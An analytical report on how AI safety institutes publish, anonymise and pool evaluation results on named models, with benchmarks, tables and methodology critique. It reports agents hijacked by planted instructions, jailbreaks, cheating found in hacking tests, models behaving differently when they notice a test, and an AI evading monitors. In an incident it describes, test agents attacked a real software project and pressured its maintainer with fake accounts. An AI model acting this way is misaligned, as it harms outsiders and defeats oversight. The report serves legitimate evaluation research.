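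The same benchmark can give different scores a month apart. In November the US institute scored the new Sonnet at 57% on MLAgentBench, where an agent tries to improve a machine learning system and 100% stands for the best improvement by humans. In December it scored o1 at 48% and the best comparison model at 49%. The new Sonnet was one of the comparison models by then, so unless the institute left it out of this test, the same model's score had dropped by at least eight points. A change in the set-up is the likely reason, and charts that combine scores from different reports are likely to have similar problems.

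### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The later American reports have a different purpose, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In the first big evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks, along with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models.

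The differences in security were much larger. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The evaluation also covered prices, downloads, and how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives.

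Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". A government agency instructed to assess a rival country's products is not neutral, and it can slant a comparison by choosing what to measure. In this case, other people can check much of the work because the DeepSeek models are free to download and many of the benchmarks are public. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, but in 2026 it found a newer DeepSeek model to be cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

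On 12 December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released five weeks earlier. It found Kimi the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. On Cybench, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40%, far behind GPT-5's 73.5%. "Modest" seems a bit harsh for the mathematics, since Kimi scored about seven points higher than V3.1 on the two tests and beat GPT-5 on one of them.

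The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, set out to estimate how far the model was behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The idea is that a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability of success is

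p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, so it can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. CAISI then converts ability into points. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are roughly 13 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's level was similar to that of GPT-5, so CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at about eight months.

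DeepSeek's own results gave a lag of only about two months. Both figures come from real test scores, and most of the difference is due to the choice of tests. On mathematics benchmarks, where every leading model now scores above 90%, DeepSeek was nearly level with GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and a developer can't train a model for a test it has never seen. Testing of this kind is probably the most useful thing an institute can add to what developers publish about themselves, though outsiders can't examine the unpublished tests either.

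A single ability score also hides differences between skills. The formula treats a model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking as if it were average at both. The separate hacking score, which CAISI also published from July, is much more informative for questions about risk.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July, a month after the model came out. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It tested hacking partly with ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the possible points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos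 Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public.

CAISI did not need Z.ai's consent to evaluate GLM-5.2, because it could download the model's parameters and run them on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. The evaluation also includes named scores for closed American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI measured those models' abilities with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so both companies must have agreed to cooperate.

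In safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building an attack step by step without any stated bad intention. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI graded only whether GLM-5.2 answered these questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't establish that they would have helped anyone.

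A week later the two institutes published another joint test, of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and covered only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report six days earlier, another sign that small differences in set-up affect scores. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

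### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's reports on closed models are mostly short web posts, less detailed than the joint reports of 2024. The most important one in 2026 is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but considered it too dangerous for general release. As a result, AISI was one of the few outside bodies that could test it, and the public could not check the results.

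Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company takes many steps across several computers. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them.

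Earlier in 2026 AISI had published a study of seven models on The Last Ones and a second simulation. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker with more money or time could presumably get further.

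Mythos Preview failed to complete the second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first, so AISI cautioned that the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Luck could explain much of the increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones, because the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate overlap. With ten attempts, the interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes and about 31% to 83% for six. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the new version was stronger.

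The May test also showed that a name may not identify a closed model precisely. AISI got different results from two versions of Mythos Preview a month apart. An open-weight model's parameters stay the same once downloaded, so a later tester can use exactly the same file. The result "Mythos Preview completed the simulation in three of ten attempts" is therefore incomplete without the month.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in the spring that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the simulations. AISI has also used its hacking tests to estimate how fast the length of task that models can complete on their own is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Mythos Preview and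 GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, although AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, with the same limit of 100 million tokens. That result is close to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. The best American models by then averaged 28.5 steps. No model could finish the attack in March, but by late July a model whose parameters Moonshot was about to release publicly could finish it occasionally. TechInformed confirmed that the company later released them.

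### The July incident

In the same month, AISI accidentally produced a finding about named models. While it was testing agents on hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July, some of them acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive, with models given internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI published the report on 4 August, a week after it noticed the problem.

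In ten of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Cyber Daily quoted AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them from one source. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, most of the behaviour came from an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a couple of actions from one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm from them, according to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026).

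On 23 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a longer account of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people's systems rely on. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI replayed the situation and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

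A hacking test measures what a model can do when somebody tells it to attack. In the July incident, nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, so it is evidence of what a model may do without being asked. It is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use, such as when a customer asks Mythos 5 to fix a spreadsheet, because AISI had switched off some filters and given the agents a hacking task.

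AISI was also reporting on itself and had an obvious interest in how the event was portrayed, but it named both models and gave the number of runs. Unusually, the developer also published an account of the same event. Anthropic released its own assessment in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Are open models reported more fully?

The published reports on named models only partly support the expectation that institutes publish more about open-weight models than about closed ones. One would expect this because an institute can test an open-weight model without asking anyone for permission.

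| Model and date of report | Parameters | Subjects | Comparison models | Withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Closed | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Named | AISI's biology results |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Closed | Biology, hacking, software and AI development | Named | AISI's biology results |
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Open | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Named | Private benchmarks |
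| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Open | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption | Named | Safeguard tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | Hacking | Named | All other subjects |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Open | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics, cost | Named | PortBench tasks; safeguard tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Open | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, safeguards | Named | PortBench tasks; safeguard questions |
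| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not yet open | Hacking | Grouped in the written findings | Most other tests |

Since 2025, reports on open models have been broader than those on closed models. AISI's post on Mythos Preview covers one subject, while CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers six and explains how CAISI ran the model, including the type of chip. The institutes tested Kimi K3 in the few days before Moonshot published its parameters, when it was in practice a closed model. They ran only some of their hacking tests, citing the way Moonshot hosted the model, and the resulting report is as narrow as the one on Mythos Preview.

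The joint tests of 2024 are the main evidence that a developer's control over access doesn't have to lead to thin reporting. Both models were closed and unreleased when the institutes tested them, yet the reports were broad and detailed and included the poor results on safeguards. Reporting in the United States changed between 2024 and 2025, but openness can't explain the change, since Claude and GPT models were just as closed in 2024.

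Nationality is a better explanation for CAISI's choice of models. All the open models it chose as subjects for these reports are Chinese, and the White House has instructed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open and American, in both of its 2025 evaluations, but only for comparison. If ease of access mattered most, gpt-oss would have been an obvious subject for its own report. This is only one example, though, and CAISI may simply have thought that a weaker American model was of little interest. A detailed CAISI report on a closed Chinese model or an open American one would be more informative than another on DeepSeek.

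AISI treats the two kinds of model more equally. Its July comparison of open and closed models named models of both kinds, and found open ones four to seven months behind on individual hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the part about The Last Ones, where the gap was larger. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time at hacking. Clark, who has a stake in the comparison as a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest.

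Results on some subjects go unpublished whether or not a model is open. None of the reports in the table gives results on whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. AISI did not publish its biology findings on two closed models, and CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions but not how good the answers were. Publishing such details is as dangerous for an open model as for a closed one, and perhaps more so, because the developer cannot withdraw an open model or add a filter after the institute has announced what it can do.

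Open models have a lasting advantage as evidence because outside scientists can check the results. A sceptical scientist can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's public tests, but would need OpenAI's agreement to repeat the tests of GPT-5.5 with its safeguards off. Both models' scores are in the same table, and a body that assesses the science for governments can cite both, but without OpenAI's agreement it can have only the GLM-5.2 scores checked.

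### From a test score to a risk

Estimating the risk of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help requires knowing who has access to the model, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves, and how much the model adds to what attackers could do without it. The institutes' reports contain little of this information, and in 2024 the institutes explicitly declined to judge from their tests whether the models were safe to release.

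The scores can understate a model's ability because testers have limited time and money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast frontier models seem to be improving. Scores can also be too high. On 21 July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the hidden text through a flaw in the test, instead of by breaking into the target, has not shown the skill that the testers wanted to measure. A score is much more useful if the testers have read through what the model did, as experts from the US institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency did for o1.

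The simulated networks are also easier to attack than most real ones. The Last Ones has no defenders or security software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker can already access. The finding still matters because many small businesses have such systems, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a bank. AISI plans to test models against networks with active defences, partly because the current networks are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

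Sceptics argue that hacking benchmarks, or Anthropic's warnings, may exaggerate the danger of Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on the model. They point out that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of these benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it to the public. This is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But the institutes tested GPT-5.5 with some safeguards off, and the public version had those safeguards on. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that the ability is less dangerous than it sounds, that the safeguards work well enough, or that attackers are slow to adopt new tools. Benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

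The same score without safeguards also means different things for open and closed models. For GPT-5.5, which is closed, it describes what an attacker could do after stealing the model or finding a reliable jailbreak. For GLM-5.2, which is open, it is closer to what an attacker can do today, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treated its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. An open model that is several months behind in ability could be the more immediate danger, which a ranking by ability alone would not show.

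Experiments with people come closer to measuring an effect in the world. The institute paper that does this most directly is the study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, which measured how people's views changed after they talked to a model. For hacking, the nearest equivalent would be a trial in which people of ordinary skill attack a defended network with and without a model's help. AISI listed such trials as future work in the o1 report. In 2026 it tested Mythos Preview working alone, so the results don't show how much the model would help a human attacker who can step in when it gets stuck.

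## Results published only in part

UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, which ended in November 2024. *Updates on AISI's work*, its dated list of posts, includes no report on a named model before the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month. Other findings are public only in part. AISI has published scores without the models' names, and trends drawn from many models. The international network has published joint tests that its members ran mainly to compare their methods. Developers have also summarised outside tests of their own models in system cards.

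### Five models named after colours

UK AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, just before an AI summit in Seoul. Its *Fourth progress report* described them as "headline results" from tests it had run in April. The public was already using all five models tested, but UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* identified them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers did not know the models' names or whether UK AISI had been given the latest versions.

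AISI asked the models more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. It also put the questions to human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each one. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. In hacking, the best models solved more than half of 83 public challenges for high-school students but struggled with 12 for university students. The models did about as well on ten private challenges, so leaked answers probably don't explain the scores.

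The colour labels at least let a reader follow one model from test to test. Green was slightly weaker than the experts on the science questions. It completed fewer than 10% of the short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. It also complied with up to 28% of openly harmful requests without any attempt to trick it. Green was therefore less capable than some of the others and easier to misuse, which an average over the five models would have hidden. But a company using Green in May 2024 had no way to find out that its model was Green. The comparison is also incomplete, because AISI gave safeguard results for only four of the models and software results for only three.

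When AISI used its own simple jailbreaks, every model in the safeguard tests answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Anonymity mattered least for this finding, the most alarming one, because readers can take a weakness shared by all the models seriously without knowing their names. Names matter when the models differ, as they did in how often they complied without a jailbreak. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model so that it could fix the weaknesses, but customers could not use the published results to choose between products.

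### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute combined results from more than 30 systems in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on laboratory experiments that go wrong | Below human experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts' score |
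| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% success, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get past safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

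Some of the social research studied people, not models. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. In reporting its own tests, AISI wrote: "We do not label specific models or companies." It also withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

The last row of the table covers AISI's comparison of two leading systems by how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different harmful requests. The second system took about 40 times as long, and AISI offered this as an example of progress in safeguards. But AISI did not say who made the two systems, so readers cannot tell whether they came from the same company. If they did, that company's safeguards improved greatly in half a year. If not, the difference may mostly reflect one company having put more work into its safeguards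 than the other. AISI found large differences of that kind even among very recent models. Some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours.

Readers also can't infer which models are safer from how capable they are. Using data from a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so the score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). Anyone choosing a model for a hospital or a bank would want to know which ones attackers got past quickly.

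Many of the charts have a line showing the best score so far. The line can never fall, so a new model that does worse than an old one doesn't affect it, and one inflated score keeps it too high until a later model scores higher. Inflated scores are a realistic worry, since AISI later found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A reader who suspects that a jump in the line is a mistake could check by running the model on similar tasks, but would need to know which model it was.

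AISI also noted a distortion from dating each model by its first release, because it had tested later versions of some models from before 2025. The early scores may therefore be too high for their dates, which would make progress look slower than it was. If the models were named, an outsider could look up the versions and correct the dates.

One of the most important findings is vaguer still. AISI wrote that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate, and no figure for novices without a model. This is much closer to the real question about biological misuse than a score on an exam, but without those numbers nobody can tell whether the model made a small difference or a decisive one. (AISI said it aimed to release more of these results.)

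AISI also looked for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging. But in a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. Other researchers would presumably like to know which models these were, because that affects how far they can trust those models' scores on every other test.

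AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. Its list of posts had no second edition by 26 October 2026, so the pooled figures stop at models released by October 2025. AISI has updated some trends separately, such as the growing length of hacking tasks that models can complete.

Pooling does make it easier to publish results for models that AISI tested before release or with different safeguards from the public version. A company has good reason to object to a headline about the hacking skills of a product it hasn't launched, but much less reason to object to one unlabelled point in a trend. Without pooling, AISI might have had to leave those results out or argue with several companies over every chart. For some purposes, the models' names also hardly matter. A minister deciding how quickly to prepare can learn a lot from knowing that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under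 5% to over 40% in less than two years, even without knowing who made the models.

This argument is strong for unreleased models but much weaker for a chatbot that had been on sale since 2023. AISI could have named the older models, although that might have helped readers identify the rest by elimination, since so few companies make frontier models. AISI's 2026 reports on named models suggest that, at least for hacking, naming models is less of an obstacle to publishing results than its decision to anonymise them all in 2025 implied.

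### Joint tests by the network

The network has run three joint exercises. In each, the members mainly aimed to learn how to test models together, so they did not judge whether any model was safe.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | Singapore, Japan and the UK in the lead, with other members | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK |
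| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Labelled A to F |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading, multilingual knowledge | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the pilot in a short report. Three institutes ran the same open-weight model on the same public tests but got different scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first measured 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

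The teams found the error because each could compare its own score with the others'. If they had published only an average, readers would have seen a plausible 93.7% and had no reason to look for a bug.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the differences were deliberate. The institutes scored answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall R (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

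F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On a simple reading test, the US institute told the model to reason step by step, gave it more detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The model scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for Singapore's institute and 73.3% for the UK's, which both used basic instructions. Careful prompting therefore raised the score by up to nine points. AISI later saw a similar effect in hacking, where two weeks of work on an unnamed model's tools and instructions raised its score by nearly ten percentage points. Readers need to know the set-up as well as the model's name, because a gap of that size between two published scores can come entirely from how the testers set up the model.

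For the second exercise, members translated about 6,000 prompts into ten languages and used another AI model to grade the responses. The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but people who knew the languages disagreed with them in several cases, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The UK also ran two sets of hacking tests on Mistral Large, one of which was an internal benchmark from France, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) named both models but gave no safety scores, and warned readers not to treat the tests as a sign that a system was safe. A fuller report followed in June 2025.

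The third exercise was the largest. The United States did not take part, although the hacking tests used the American institute's version of Cybench. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* described the purpose as aligning the members' approaches to testing agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, that test results and model capabilities were "not the primary focus".

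Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with hidden malicious instructions, or were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one contains a password. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open one, passed 23%. In the previous exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the highest pass rates were around 99%.

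An agent could fail a task by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to carry it out, so a pass rate of 46% doesn't mean that Model A did harm in the other 54% of cases. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. With only one run of 156 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 46% is also about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

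Canada's institute found a more worrying pattern in the Farsi results. Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about leaking information. After reading through what the agents had done, the institute concluded that they were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones, rather than more careful. They often left a harmful task half finished that they would have completed in English. The institute expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. This finding about risk is in an appendix to a study of methods and concerns two models that outsiders cannot identify.

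The exercise also tested two AI models as graders of the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin. These disagreements matter for other published results because institutes increasingly use automated graders to save the cost of human ones.

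In the hacking tests, AISI, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office each ran two open models, E and F, under different settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) also mentions the EU's role. In the detailed results, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was hardly affected, but in the key findings the models are the other way round. The detailed results are probably right, because they include a specific figure for the fall in E's average score on one benchmark, about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Outsiders can't check this because Seah and colleagues didn't name the models. If they had, anyone with enough computing power could have downloaded both and repeated the test.

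It is unclear why the members withheld the names of open models when they had named all the models in the earlier exercises. They may have wanted to keep attention on the methods, since a ranking of two named models would probably have attracted more press coverage than a lesson about temperature settings.

The models' anonymity also makes it harder to judge whether the lessons still apply. The testers found that doubling the limit on an agent's output from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. They cautioned that more capable models might behave differently, and in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did. It was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. If readers knew which models E and F were, they could compare them with newer ones and make a reasonable guess about when the lessons stopped applying.

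Some lessons don't depend on the models. In one hacking task, the instructions gave a file name ending in ".txt" instead of ".py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical problems, such as missing files and services that didn't respond, appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. These problems may have made the tested models look weaker than they were, though more capable models would probably have found a way around many of them.

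South Korea and Singapore later ran a smaller exercise to follow up on the results about data leaks. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* examines whether agents can do multi-step work, such as customer service, without revealing sensitive data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the two institutes wanted more realistic tasks and tools than those in the larger exercise.

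The network as a whole has since turned to written guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) advises evaluators always to use the same scoring rules when they compare models. It allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but evaluators should document what they changed and why. If institutes followed this advice and published the documentation, outsiders would find it much easier to explain differences like those in the pilot. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people, and refers readers elsewhere for most of the special problems of testing agents, although these three kinds of test bear most directly on risk. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that members would work on further guidance, particularly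 for agents.

### Outside tests in developers' system cards

A system card makes clear which model the results are about, but the developer chooses what to report about an outside test and how to phrase it. Other researchers have begun to review these cards. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian research centre compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models. Such a review can find claims that lack evidence, but it can't establish whether a summary of a confidential test is fair unless somebody sees the tester's own account.

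The introduction to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers external testing in less than a page, although a card can also report outside results in its chapters on particular risks. Readers don't have to depend on the card for AISI's hacking results, because AISI published its own, fuller account. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on external testing that is about as short, but AISI's later publications were about the July incident. They help readers judge the model's behaviour but don't replace the results of a planned test before release.

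OpenAI and UK AISI gave different accounts of how GPT-6 Astra behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, described Astra as "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Forkast, a trade news site, this included writing malicious code, inventing fake identities and getting malware into software repositories.

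Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less often in everyday work and still do worse in a rare situation. OpenAI's figure covers a huge number of ordinary coding tasks, while AISI's simulations concern one serious kind of attack. Astra may also be better at attacking than older models without being more inclined to do it, since OpenAI rated it as the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A fair assessment needs both results and the details of the two tests, because someone who read only OpenAI's overview would conclude that Astra was safer than its predecessor in this respect, and someone who read only AISI's headline would conclude the opposite.

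OpenAI also disclosed unfavorable findings in the card, including that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. But readers still can't tell what a developer has left out.

Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's card several times in its first month. On 9 September it added that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and on 22 September it corrected some scores on a health benchmark. These changes improved the card, and OpenAI listed them in a change log, but anyone who cites an institute's finding from a card needs to record the card's version, just as they need to record the month of a test on a closed model.

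A summary can also be too vague to be useful. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low, and added that outside testing by METR had produced findings "consistent with this assessment". That phrase could equally mean that METR looked hard for a problem and found none, or that it ran a short test that would have missed one. METR is a nonprofit and not a government institute, but a developer could describe an institute's test in the same way. Readers would learn far more from a single score with a note on how much access the testers had.

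In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents during hacking evaluations. These disclosures may well include AISI's report on Mythos 5, which came out in early August. If so, AISI's decision to publish led Anthropic to state a higher risk in its own card.

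A developer also has some control over which tests take place. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in May 2024 that AISI could get access to models only if companies agreed. It also warned that companies could game evaluations by training a model on the test questions or by being strategic about which evaluations to use.

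In September 2026 Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A year earlier the company had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development. So the card could include no British pre-release result. Only selected American organisations can use Mythos 5.1, so AISI can't test it as an ordinary customer either. It could still test Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model, but presumably with the safeguards that Anthropic relaxes for Mythos users.

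## What the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports cite

Government tests play a very small part in the 2026 edition of the Report. In its sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite 249 different works. Of these, they mark 60 as industry work and credit one by name to a government AI institute. Most of their conclusions about these three risks would stand without the institutes' tests. The institutes' work matters more in the section on persuasion and in the discussion of safeguards, where it appears as research papers.

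### Counting the references

The 2026 edition's reference list has more than 1,450 entries. An asterisk marks an entry as "industry-affiliated" if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Government work has no such mark, so readers can count the company sources by their asterisks but would have to look up where each author worked to find every paper from a government institute.

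The table below counts each work once per section, including works that appear only in a table, box or caption. The last column counts only works that the text or a caption attributes to an institute by name.

| Part of the 2026 edition | Works cited | Marked as industry | Credited by name to an institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 (35%) | 0 |
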